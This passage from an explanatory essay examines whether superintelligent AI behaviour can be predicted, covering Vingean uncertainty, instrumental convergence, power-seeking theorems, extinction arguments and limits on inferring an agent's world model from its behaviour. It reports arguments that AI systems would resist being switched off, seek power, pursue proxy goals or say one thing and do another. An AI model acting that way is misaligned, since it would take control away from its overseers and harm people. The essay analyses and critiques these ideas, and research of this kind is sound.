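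They suggest that for many problems, the only way to learn how good the approximate solutions are and how much computing they need may be to find the solutions and run them. In data compression, for example, a file has a shortest exact description, and any shorter description loses detail. In general, nobody can work out how much detail a description of a given length could keep without running all the candidate programs.

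Genewein and colleagues hedge this with "may be". They ask whether a superintelligence's capabilities are fundamentally unpredictable and answer "Not quite". They recommend measuring how performance changes as systems grow and extrapolating from that, with theory as a supplement.

The table compares the results.

| Result | What it assumes | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
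| Proof from predicting to matching | The system is smarter than any person, and the person predicts unaided and in time | Correct prediction of practically every decision | Running a copy; partial or statistical prediction; predicting outcomes and properties |
| Self-prediction argument | No system can be certain of its own decisions in advance, and the system can use any algorithm that predicts it | Certainty that a highly intelligent system will act safely | Probabilistic forecasts; predictors that the system can't use; properties that hold whatever it decides |
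| Halting problem | Programs have unlimited memory and time | One method that determines, for every program, whether it stops | Particular programs, restricted classes of program and finite machines |
| Harm reduction | A program can run any computation and then do harm | One test that separates all harmful programs from all harmless ones | Cautious tests with false alarms; systems that people design to be checkable |
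| Rice's theorem | The property concerns what a program computes, and only some programs have it | One test for that property that works on every program | Particular programs; some properties of how a program computes |
| Computational irreducibility | The computation has no shortcut, which is often a conjecture | Getting the exact result with much less work than running it | Faster computers; rougher predictions |
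| Unknown quality of approximations | Finding out how good they are has no shortcut, which is a suggestion and not a theorem | Knowing a system's best possible performance from theory alone | Measuring real systems and extrapolating |

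## Predicting results from goals when the actions are unknown

Vingean uncertainty means being unsure of a smarter agent's actions while being confident of the result. It is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about greater-than-human intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that nobody could write it.

IBM's engineers also had trouble predicting Deep Blue's moves. Garry Kasparov, the champion it beat, writes in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, published in The New York Review of Books, that it evaluated 200 million possible moves a second, far too many for anyone to follow. Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, points out in its article *Vingean uncertainty* that the engineers could still be sure the program would try to win, because they understood how it chose between positions.

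Whether Deep Blue would win also depended on its opponent. Its engineers had good reason to expect it to beat almost anyone, but Kasparov had defeated an earlier version in 1996, and Deep Blue won the 1997 match by only 3½ points to 2½.

Arbital uses a thought experiment to show that confidence about the result doesn't come from forecasts of the individual moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, and an observer with no idea which it will choose gives each a 5% chance. RandomBlue is a program that picks its moves at random using the observer's probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks bad to her, she has probably missed something, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

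Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had raised a similar puzzle in 2008 in *Belief in Intelligence*. He was too weak a chess player to tell Kasparov's style from that of a lesser grandmaster, so in any position he would have guessed the same move for both. But he could still test his belief that Kasparov was the better player by predicting that Kasparov would win when the two met. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city can't predict a taxi driver's turns but can predict that the taxi will arrive at the airport.

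### Forecasting a game from ratings

Chess players use the Elo rating system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, to make forecasts of this kind. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. With a lead of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game |
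|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

An expected score of 0.91 can mean less than a 91% chance of winning, because a draw counts as half a win. For example, 82 wins and 18 draws in 100 games would average 0.91. The forecaster calculates the ratings from the results of earlier games, so she doesn't have to predict any moves or know how either player thinks.

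Predicting the winner of a chess game from the players' ratings requires assuming that both want to win and that they start on equal terms. A player rated 800 points higher than his opponent may lose if somebody has bribed him to, or if he starts without his queen. His chess rating is also no reason to expect him to win at poker. There is no comparable rating for an AGI's ability to get its way in the world, because there are no earlier contests to base one on. The AGI might also start at a disadvantage, since people would control the hardware it ran on.

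### When the options are not limited to a board

In noughts and crosses, a person who knows the basic strategy can always draw, even against a perfect player, because the game is simple enough for people to consider every option. A system is cognitively uncontainable when people can't consider all of its options, so it may do something nobody thought of. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that even noughts and crosses is simple only while the players are limited to the nine squares. A program with internet access could pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

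Deep Blue could not try to win by acting outside the game, for example by hiring a bystander to help. The computer scientist Drew McDermott wrote in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997) that it could win a chess game but could not recognise a chess piece, let alone pick one up. An AGI's developers would find it much harder to rule out actions outside its assigned task.

In a stronger form of uncontainability, people would not recognise that the system's solution would work even if they saw it in advance. Arbital gives the example of showing a drawing of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century. They would not have known the physics behind it, so they could not have told that it was a good way to cool a house.

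Knowing a system's goal helps people predict the result it is aiming for, but often not the side effects. People who didn't understand how an air conditioner works could still have predicted that it would cool a house if they were convinced that its makers were competent and wanted a cool house. But they could not have predicted that gases used in such machines would later damage the ozone layer. A forecaster can list every possible result of a chess game beforehand, because it can end only in a win, a loss or a draw, but in an open domain the list may omit the result that matters most.

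She may also have trouble putting an upper limit on what the system can achieve. Some limits are predictable, because extra intelligence doesn't help with every problem. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem rich if more computing power leads to better solutions. Guessing a long random password isn't rich, since no wrong guess is closer to success than any other. A superintelligence that could only guess would probably fail too, but one with other options might persuade someone to tell it the password.

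### Using goals in place of an algorithm

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, a forecaster applies the laws of nature to its physical make-up. From the design stance, she assumes it will do what its makers intended, as when she expects an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. If a chess program can save its queen in only one way, she predicts that move without knowing its code.

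The intentional stance can fail when a system is less rational than it looks. One of Dennett's examples is a digger wasp that brings a paralysed cricket to its burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside, apparently to check that all is well. The wasp looks like a careful parent. But if someone moves the cricket a few centimetres during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again. In a much-repeated account, an observer did this forty times and the wasp checked every time. Other wasps have stopped after a few repetitions. A forecaster who assumed a rational parent would have expected all of them to stop, since the burrow had not changed.

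The computer scientist Allen Newell proposed a similar approach in 1980. He described a system at what he called the knowledge level, using only its goals, its knowledge and its possible actions. If the system knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it will choose that action. Suppose a hospital robot has to deliver medicine to the third floor and knows that the lift is broken. If there is one ramp, the forecaster can predict that the robot will take it, no matter how the robot stores its map. If there are two equally good ramps, she can't predict which it will take.

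A more serious limitation is that knowledge-level descriptions leave out the limits on a system's reasoning, which depend on its algorithm and hardware. In chess, the rules determine the best move in any position, even if working it out would take an impossible amount of computation. At the knowledge level, two players who know the rules and want to win should therefore play equally well. In practice their ratings may differ by 800 points, because one can work out much more than the other in the time available. Newell accepted that descriptions at this level were often incomplete.

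### Means that serve many goals

Dennett's and Newell's methods both require the forecaster to know or guess the system's goals, but some predictions may be possible without doing either. Suppose explorers find an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. Arbital suggests that they could infer that it was built to distribute energy efficiently, even if they didn't know what the aliens wanted the energy for.

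Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would pursue some of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that even a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off unless its designers took care to prevent this, because it can't win games while it is off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later listed five means that would help with a wide range of goals: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, thinking better, improving technology and acquiring resources. In outline, the argument is:

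1. The system has goals and chooses actions for their expected results.
2. For a wide range of goals and situations, certain things, such as survival and resources, would make success more likely.
3. A capable system will recognise this and pursue those things.
4. So capable systems with very different goals will probably pursue the same things.

Concluding that people would lose control requires the further assumption that the system would pursue these things far enough to take power from humanity.

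The premise that the system has goals may be false. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* discusses a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, in which very advanced AI consists of many separate services. One might translate documents and another design circuits, with no single agent pursuing a long-term aim. Even an agent might not know enough to protect itself. According to Arbital, a system would try to resist its off switch only if it knew it had one and could choose actions for their consequences in many domains.

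Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the premise about usefulness also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Suppose a system's goal is to calculate as many digits of π as possible this afternoon. Looking for a faster computer may produce more digits than doing nothing, but fewer than starting the calculation immediately.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

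Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward, and always follows the best possible plan for collecting rewards. They asked which actions would be best under most ways of assigning rewards to states.

In a smaller example, a robot can either switch itself off permanently or stay on and then settle permanently in the library or the workshop. The rewards for these three final states are 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the robot's goal is to reach the state with the highest reward.

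| Reward for off | Reward for library | Reward for workshop | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases. In the proof, swapping the rewards for "off" and "library" turns each case where switching off is best into one where staying on is best. The first row becomes the third, and the second becomes the fourth. Switching off therefore can't be best in more than half of the cases. Staying on is also best in the last two rows, because the robot also has the workshop.

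Turner and colleagues prove this in general. If the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, then, under certain conditions on how the states connect, the action with more options is best for at least as many arrangements of any given set of rewards. They also define a state's power as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there on:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

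V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, with each step's reward counting γ times as much as the one before. R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer affect, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being off has a power of ½, the average of one such number, and being able to choose between the library and the workshop has a power of ⅔, the average of the larger of two.

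The same reasoning applies to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. If the agent cares about its average reward over a very long time, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it best to avoid dying immediately, because dying leads to a single final state while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. This is true even though most of those ways look nothing like the game's real scoring system.

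The theorem covers keeping options open but not taking things from other people. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. They acknowledged that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power, in their sense, would disempower others. They also noted that developers usually try to specify good rewards, so the arrangements are not all equally likely in practice.

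Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* later dropped the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly. The new version depends on whether changing the rewards, or some other setting, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. In the robot example, an agent that always chose the lowest reward would also stay on in four of the six cases. The result therefore depends very little on how clever the agent is and heavily on how the states are counted.

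### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this counting. Suppose engineers replace the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the robot can move between but never leave. If Dreamland has ten states, the robot has twelve possible final states, including the library and workshop. The highest reward is then in Dreamland in ten-twelfths of the arrangements, or about 83%, so most reward functions favour going there.

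If the theorem is a good guide to real systems, engineers could apparently solve the problem by building a Dreamland. A defender could reply that an intelligent agent would see that the ten states are nearly identical and value them about equally. Thorstad finds this reasonable, but points out that accepting it means giving up the idea that the number of states indicates what agents will prefer. The original model had only one state for being off because whoever drew the diagram chose to represent it that way.

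He also questions what the rearranged rewards show about any actual agent. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a man who prefers robbery, but it doesn't follow that the first man could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements in which he prefers crime, without making him any more dangerous. How dangerous he is likely to be depends on the values his upbringing tended to produce or, for an AI, the goals its training tended to produce.

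Counting the algorithms that fit a set of training data had the same difficulty. The objection therefore weakens the theorem as a forecast, but it does not show that trained systems will accept being switched off.

### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

Critics have also questioned whether a system will pursue something just because it would be useful. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, remarks that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Similarly, if an AI's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to build up resources will delay the milk.

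One could reply that a superintelligence would acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about what the superintelligence wants. That is a fair point about what counts as a cost, but if two systems want the same things, the more capable one will often need less time to get a given resource, so greater ability can make some pursuits more worthwhile.

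Gallow then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the agent's desires are random, so that given two complete plans, they are equally likely to favour either one. He finds that the agent is still somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to make choices that allow more options later.

His example of the last tendency is a game in which the agent sees one prize a day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes and random desires, the chance that it likes the first prize best is one in ten, so it will wait on the first day nine times out of ten if waiting carries no penalty.

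An agent that keeps its options open may still risk its survival, though. Gallow imagines an agent that can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Random desires can make it much more likely to play, because all the possible later choices come after pulling the trigger. Removing people might protect an agent's options, but it might also reduce them, since people create many of the decisions an agent faces.

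Thorstad adds that agents usually care about more than one thing. He would like more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors. An AI that cared even modestly about people might likewise stop well short of killing them.

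Whether real systems will care enough is an empirical question. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and said it would aim to save lives without causing unnecessary harm. This shows that it could recognise the moral objection when someone raised the idea, but is much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do during months of unsupervised research.

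*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power helps with many goals, but that the claim may be of limited use for prediction, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. For example, a person choosing between money and political office may find that each would give her abilities that the other would not.

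### From reward functions to trained systems

Turner now doubts the original theorem's relevance for another reason. He thinks the paper was wrong to treat reward as what a trained agent tries to obtain. The trained system may aim at something other than what earned reward in training, or at nothing.

Thorstad gives the example of an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. When they put it in surroundings with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. The researchers knew exactly what they had rewarded, but the agent had also learned to pursue something else. Showing that a claim holds for most reward functions therefore doesn't show that it holds for most of the goals that training would produce.

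Turner also thinks perfectly optimal behaviour is a misleading starting point for thinking about AI safety. He still finds the mathematics informative about systems that choose actions by how much of something, such as diamonds, those actions lead to. He thinks his later paper with Tadepalli is more likely to apply to realistic agents. Even with that paper, we would still need to find out what a particular system has learned to pursue.

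### Is the end point easier to predict than the path?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predict that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. They argue that nobody can say how a conflict with a superintelligence would unfold, but that the outcome is much easier to predict.

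Forecasters can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. For example, they can predict that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water, though nobody can track every water molecule. Predicting the result of a chess game is similar, but it also depends on knowing what the players want. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give a superintelligence strange goals that nobody chose. They don't claim to know what those goals would be, but they argue that almost any such goal would be easier to achieve with the resources that people need to live.

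Suppose a forecaster is 60% sure that a system has a certain goal, and expects a system with that goal to get the result it wants 99% of the time. This contributes 0.60 × 0.99 = 0.594 to the probability of that result. The rest depends on whether the other possible goals, which share the remaining 40%, would lead to the same result. If none of them would, the total stays at about 59%, and if all of them would, it rises to about 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect claiming that almost every goal leads to the same result, so uncertainty about the goal hardly matters. This requires a very strong form of instrumental convergence, which Gallow and Thorstad dispute. Nobody has a well-tested way to weigh the goals that training might produce, as physicists do for the possible arrangements of molecules in a glass.

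The prediction also seems to require a lasting goal. A learned algorithm might instead contain a collection of habits, or pursue different aims in different situations. If a chess program switched every few moves between trying to win and trying to lose, we could not predict the result from an 800-point rating lead. Even a 1% chance of changing its goal each day would leave an agent with only about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of keeping the same goal for 100 days.

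Someone who expects stable goals can reply that a capable agent would protect the goals it has, and Gallow's analysis gives this some support. But *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to pursue a goal of its own. This may be right about rationality, but developers could still build a planner that judges every future by the goals it has now. That planner would count a change of goals as a loss before making it.

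Commercial pressure may also produce some stability, because companies want agents that can keep working on a task for weeks. But such an agent could have no aim beyond the task. It might finish each assignment and wait for the next, much as a taxi driver takes one passenger to the airport and another to the station.

The objection that a system's goals may be unstable is weaker against a prediction of extinction than against most other predictions. Extinction is permanent, so the system would need to keep a harmful goal only long enough to cause it. For the same reason, a system with several changing goals might be dangerous if any one of them led to extinction.

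The outcome still depends on the path, because people might stop the system along the way. A chess rating reflects how well a player copes with the opponent's replies, but humanity and a superintelligence have no past contests from which to estimate how well the system would cope with human responses. Someone who expects several failed attempts first, each giving people a chance to respond, should be less confident about the outcome than someone who expects the first attempt to succeed.

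Deep Blue's engineers knew its goal because they had written it into the program. Nobody writes a trained model's goals this way, so a forecaster has to infer them, largely from the model's past behaviour.

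## How far past behaviour fixes behaviour in new situations

Behaviour alone rarely reveals a goal, because the same choice can follow from many combinations of goals and beliefs. A nurse who gives a patient a pill may want him to recover and believe the pill will help. Someone who wanted to kill him and believed the pill was poison would do the same. An observer who knows the belief can infer the goal, or can infer something about the belief from the goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an AI agent's goal from its behaviour and a known world model, while *General agents contain world models* (2025) infers the world model from the behaviour and a known goal.

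A forecaster who knows an agent's goal and has watched it for years may still be unable to predict its choices in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much she can infer from such observations.

### What the forecaster assumes

Bellot and colleagues take the intentional stance, which means they describe an agent by its beliefs and goals. They use "belief" to mean a probability in a world model that accounts for the agent's choices. They make no claim about how the agent computes those choices, so their results hold for any architecture that behaves as they assume.

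They assume the agent takes the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model. Utility is a number between 0 and 1 that the observer can measure, such as 1 if a patient recovers and 0 if not. They also assume the world model is correct about the effects of the agent's decisions in the environment where people have observed the agent. If a treatment cures 60% of patients there, the model must give it a 60% success rate. They call an agent with such a model "grounded".

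The world model has to be a structural causal model, which contains, for each variable, a rule that determines its value from other variables and hidden factors. To predict what would happen if a drug held everyone's blood pressure at one level, a modeller replaces the rule for blood pressure with that level and leaves the other rules unchanged.

Finally, the observer needs unlimited data on the results of each decision, so the agent must have sometimes tried every decision in every kind of situation. Under these assumptions, the agent's choices in the familiar environment are easy to predict, because it will choose whatever has worked best there.

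### Two world models that fit the same record

In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Each patient's blood pressure is at one of two levels, A or B. Patients fall into five equally common types, but nobody can see a patient's type. The table shows which treatments would cure each type under two possible world models, X and Y, first at the patient's usual blood pressure and then at level A.

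| Type | Usual level | Cured at usual level by | Cured at level A by (model X) | Cured at level A by (model Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | B | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | B | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | A | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | B | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

At their usual blood pressure, 40% of patients recover with treatment 0 and 60% with treatment 1, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at level A. With model X, the AI expects 20% to recover with treatment 0 and 80% with treatment 1, so it will choose treatment 1. With model Y, it expects 80% to recover with treatment 0 and 40% with treatment 1, so it will choose treatment 0.

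Both models fit the record perfectly. They differ only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whose usual level is B and whom nobody has seen at level A. More data of the same kind would not help us choose between the models, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

### Deriving the bounds

An observer can still work out the lowest and highest success rates the AI could expect from each treatment. Patients who are usually at level A make up 40% of the total, and the second drug changes nothing for them. They all recover with treatment 1, so its success rate is at least 0.4. The other 60% might all fail or all recover, so the AI could expect anything from 0.4 to 1.0. With treatment 0, only half of the level-A patients recover, so the AI could expect anything from 0.2, if none of the other 60% recover, to 0.8, if they all do.

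The preference gap is the expected utility of one decision minus that of another, according to the agent's world model. The lowest possible gap is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, and 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8 for treatment 0 over treatment 1. Model Y has a gap of −0.4, so no analysis of the same record could improve on the −0.4 bound.

An observer can rule out a decision if some alternative has a positive gap over it in every world model that fits the record. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. Ruling out one of four treatments may still leave three possible, but when there are only two, weak and strong predictability are the same. The medical AI is neither weakly nor strongly predictable, because both of its smallest gaps are negative.

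Weak predictability could be enough for safety if the decision the observer rules out is the dangerous one. She would not need to know which of the others the agent would take.

### How familiar the new situation has to be

Theorem 1 in the paper gives the exact condition for ruling out a decision when something fixes a variable at a known value. If the agent has no other information about the patient and the treatments do not affect blood pressure, the smallest gap for treatment 1 over treatment 0 is

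smallest gap = p × (s₁ − s₀) − (1 − p)

Here p is the share of patients in the record who were already at the fixed level, and s₁ and s₀ are the success rates of the two treatments among them. In the example, p = 0.4, s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0.5, which gives 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.4.

The observer can rule out treatment 0 if treatment 1 did so much better among the patients already at level A that the remaining patients could not reverse the result, even if treatment 0 cured them all and treatment 1 cured none. With these success rates, more than two-thirds of the patients would have to be at level A already. If 80% were, the smallest possible gap would be 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the observer could be sure the AI would choose treatment 1.

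If p is one half or less, the formula cannot give a positive number, however large the difference between the treatments. As p approaches zero, the smallest gap approaches −1, which gives no information. The record is therefore least informative about conditions that were rare while people were watching, which may be the ones an AGI's developers worry about most.

The full theorem also covers agents that have more information about each case. Suppose the AI sees that a patient has a rash, and blood pressure can affect who gets one. Fixing everyone's blood pressure might then give a rash to all the patients who are usually at level B. If 80% of patients are usually at level A and half of those have a rash, they make up 40% of all patients, and the level B patients could add another 20%. The known patients could therefore be as few as two-thirds of everyone with a rash. With the same success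 rates, the smallest gap falls from 0.2 to 0, and the observer can no longer rule out treatment 0.

### More environments

Grounding the agent in several environments tightens the bounds or, at worst, leaves them the same. Suppose the new situation fixes both blood pressure and diet, and only 20% of patients in the ordinary record match on both. If the success rates among those patients are 100% and 50%, the smallest gap is −0.7. Now suppose the AI has also worked in a hospital where everyone takes the second drug and half of the patients have the right diet. That hospital's record gives a smallest gap of −0.25, so the observer is much closer to ruling something out, though she still can't.

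A single world model has to fit all the records, so the bounds from every environment must hold at once. The observer can therefore combine the highest minimum for one treatment, taken from one hospital, with the lowest maximum for the other treatment, taken from another hospital.

The bounds depend on the results of each treatment but not on how often the AI chose it, so a clinical trial on the same patients would give the same bounds. Observers could learn more by watching what the AI chooses in altered situations. For example, for patients on the second drug, they could offer the AI an alternative to treatment 1 with a known cure rate, and gradually raise that rate. If the AI switches at 70%, its world model gives treatment 1 a 70% success rate for those patients.

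*Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt showing that observers can exactly recover an agent's causal model of everything that affects its utility, if they know that utility and the agent chooses perfectly after every change to its surroundings. But they have to watch it choose under a very wide range of changes, and a forecaster who needs an answer before deployment may have no such observations.

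### Changes that nobody specifies

Theorem 3 concerns an agent that knows a variable will change in some way but not how. For example, someone tells the AI only that blood pressure works differently at the next hospital. Bellot and colleagues prove that the observer can't rule out any decision in this case, whatever the record contains.

In the medical example, the AI might suppose that every patient at the new hospital will be at the opposite level from usual. No patient has been observed at their opposite level, so in a world model that fits the record, treatment 0 could cure all of them and treatment 1 none, or the reverse. The gap can therefore be anything from −1 to 1. By contrast, when the second drug held everyone at level A, 40% of patients were already at that level, and their results kept the gap above −0.4.

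Some information about the new environment can restore part of the bound. Suppose the AI learns that 90% of patients at the new hospital are at level A, compared with 40% before. For patients at level A, Bellot and colleagues calculate a lower bound of about −0.55 for treatment 1 over treatment 0, though the bound in the other direction is still −1. These bounds are not always the tightest possible, so an agent may be more predictable than they suggest.

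### Inaccurate models and proxy goals

A real system's world model will contain mistakes. Bellot and colleagues allow for this by letting the AI's probabilities differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 in total. They sampled random sets of probabilities within that limit, and the smallest gaps they found were −0.55 for treatment 1 and −0.88 for treatment 0, compared with −0.4 and −0.8 without errors. Random sampling can miss the worst case. If the AI underestimates treatment 1's guaranteed success by 0.1 and treatment 0's guaranteed failure by 0.1, the smallest gap for treatment 1 is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. The same reasoning gives −0.9 for treatment 0.

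The AI may also fail to choose the best option when the difference is small. The observer can then rule out a decision only when the gap exceeds some threshold. In the version with 80% of patients at level A, a gap of 0.2 would no longer be enough to rule one out if the AI reliably chooses the better option only when the difference is above 0.3.

A more serious possibility is that training has given the agent a different goal from the one people measured, as with the agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Suppose the medical AI pursues its own notion of health, and the observer knows only that the AI counts at least 90% of officially recovered patients as healthy. With treatment 1, 40% of patients are at level A and recover, so the AI counts at least 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 of all patients as healthy. With treatment 0, it might count every patient as healthy, including those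 who officially failed to recover. The smallest gap, treatment 1 minus treatment 0, is therefore 0.36 − 1 = −0.64. For treatment 0 minus treatment 1, it is 0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82.

If the observer knows nothing about how the two goals are related, both bounds fall to −1. She needs to know the relationship only in the familiar environment, because the calculation already allows for any relationship in the new one. But for a system whose goals nobody wrote, even the 90% figure would be hard to establish.

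### Possible and probable world models

The bounds include every world model that fits the record, even strange ones. Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a limitation, since their results give the range of possible behaviour but not how likely each behaviour is. An observer who thought model Y far-fetched could reasonably bet on treatment 1. She might argue that training favours simple solutions, and that in a simple model, patients at level A would respond to a treatment in the same way whether they reached that level naturally or because of a drug.

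If she knew that the AI's model had this feature, she could be certain that the AI would choose treatment 1. Treatment 1 cured everyone at level A and treatment 0 cured half, so the AI would expect success rates of 1.0 and 0.5. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds also narrow under the weaker assumption that patients respond in the same way once they are matched on some third characteristic. But this kind of knowledge has to come from outside the record, such as from the system's design or a study of its internals.

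### Beliefs about fairness and harm

An AI's behaviour is also limited evidence of whether it believes its decisions are fair. On one definition, a decision is fair to a person if its expected result would have been the same had that person belonged to another group, such as the other sex. Suppose 70% of women recover with a treatment. The AI might believe that, had those women been men, anywhere from none to all of them would have recovered, so the difference could be anything from −0.7 to +0.3. This range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so an observer can never show from behaviour alone that the AI believes its decision is unfair, or even that it believes the decision is nearly fair. Bellot and colleagues find that behaviour does constrain the AI's beliefs about direct discrimination, which compares the groups while holding everything else fixed.

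Beliefs about harm are easier to bound. In the paper's sense, a treatment harms a patient if the patient would have done better with the alternative. In the original medical example, treatment 1 cures everyone at level A, so it can harm only patients at level B, who are 60% of all patients. Among these, treatment 0 cures a third and treatment 1 fails for two-thirds. Treatment 1 might fail for all of the patients whom treatment 0 cures, or for none of them, so the AI could believe that treatment 1 harms anywhere from 0% to 20% of all patients. The paper's printed formula for this bound seems to be wrong, because it would give the maximum possible harm for two treatments that both always work.

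### Do real systems meet the assumptions?

The main evidence that capable agents have world models is theoretical. Richens and Everitt argued in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that any agent that performs well across a wide enough range of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, whatever its training or design. *General agents contain world models* reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can achieve many different multi-step goals. An agent that looks only one step ahead need not have such a model.

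These theorems are of limited help to a forecaster because they assume an agent that already does well in new situations, which is part of what she wants to predict. Even if she could be sure of that, she would still need to find out which decision is best in those situations. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) adds that when an agent falls short on some goals, a world model that differs from the true one can fit its behaviour just as well. It suggests that general agents are typically near-optimal only at certain critical steps, so observers may be able to verify only parts of their world models.

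Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested directly whether language models act as if they have consistent beliefs. Earlier studies had found that models contradict themselves when someone rephrases a problem. Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases in each of three areas: testing patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They asked each model 16 questions about every case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at certain odds.

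Smolin and Wilder then summarised each case by a single number, the model's apparent degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80–95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Weaker models were much less predictable. The predictions for the most capable models remained accurate when the researchers fitted their method on two areas and tested it on the third.

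This is good evidence that the beliefs and choices of strong models are consistent with each other, at least for simple yes-or-no questions. If the trend continues, an AGI may be easier to describe by its beliefs than today's weaker models are. But the experiment didn't test whether those beliefs stay the same after a change like the second drug. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's beliefs can shift considerably while it reasons, so a belief inferred from one conversation may not hold in another.

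*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports a less encouraging experiment, in which neural networks tried to infer the characteristics of simulated agents from their actions. The networks identified the agents' goals with 98–100% accuracy, but identified their "belief systems", meaning how the agents interpreted those goals, at most 34% of the time. Agents with good or neutral outlooks were especially hard to tell apart. The high accuracy for goals is probably weak evidence about an AGI, because picking the right motivation from a known list is much easier than discovering one that nobody has thought of.

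Other assumptions may fail even for a coherent agent. The causal models in the paper have no feedback loops, but an AI that trades shares changes the prices it will respond to later, and real records of behaviour are finite. Developers might also train a system never to take certain harmful actions, however high their expected utility. If the training worked, an observer could rule out those actions without knowing the system's world model.

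### Asking the system

Bellot and colleagues use only what an agent does and ignore what it says. They point out that if someone asked the medical AI which treatment it would choose for patients on the second drug, its answer might not match what it later did.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) asked whether developers can train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things the developers can't observe. They prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the system's behaviour can guarantee this, even if all the feedback is correct.

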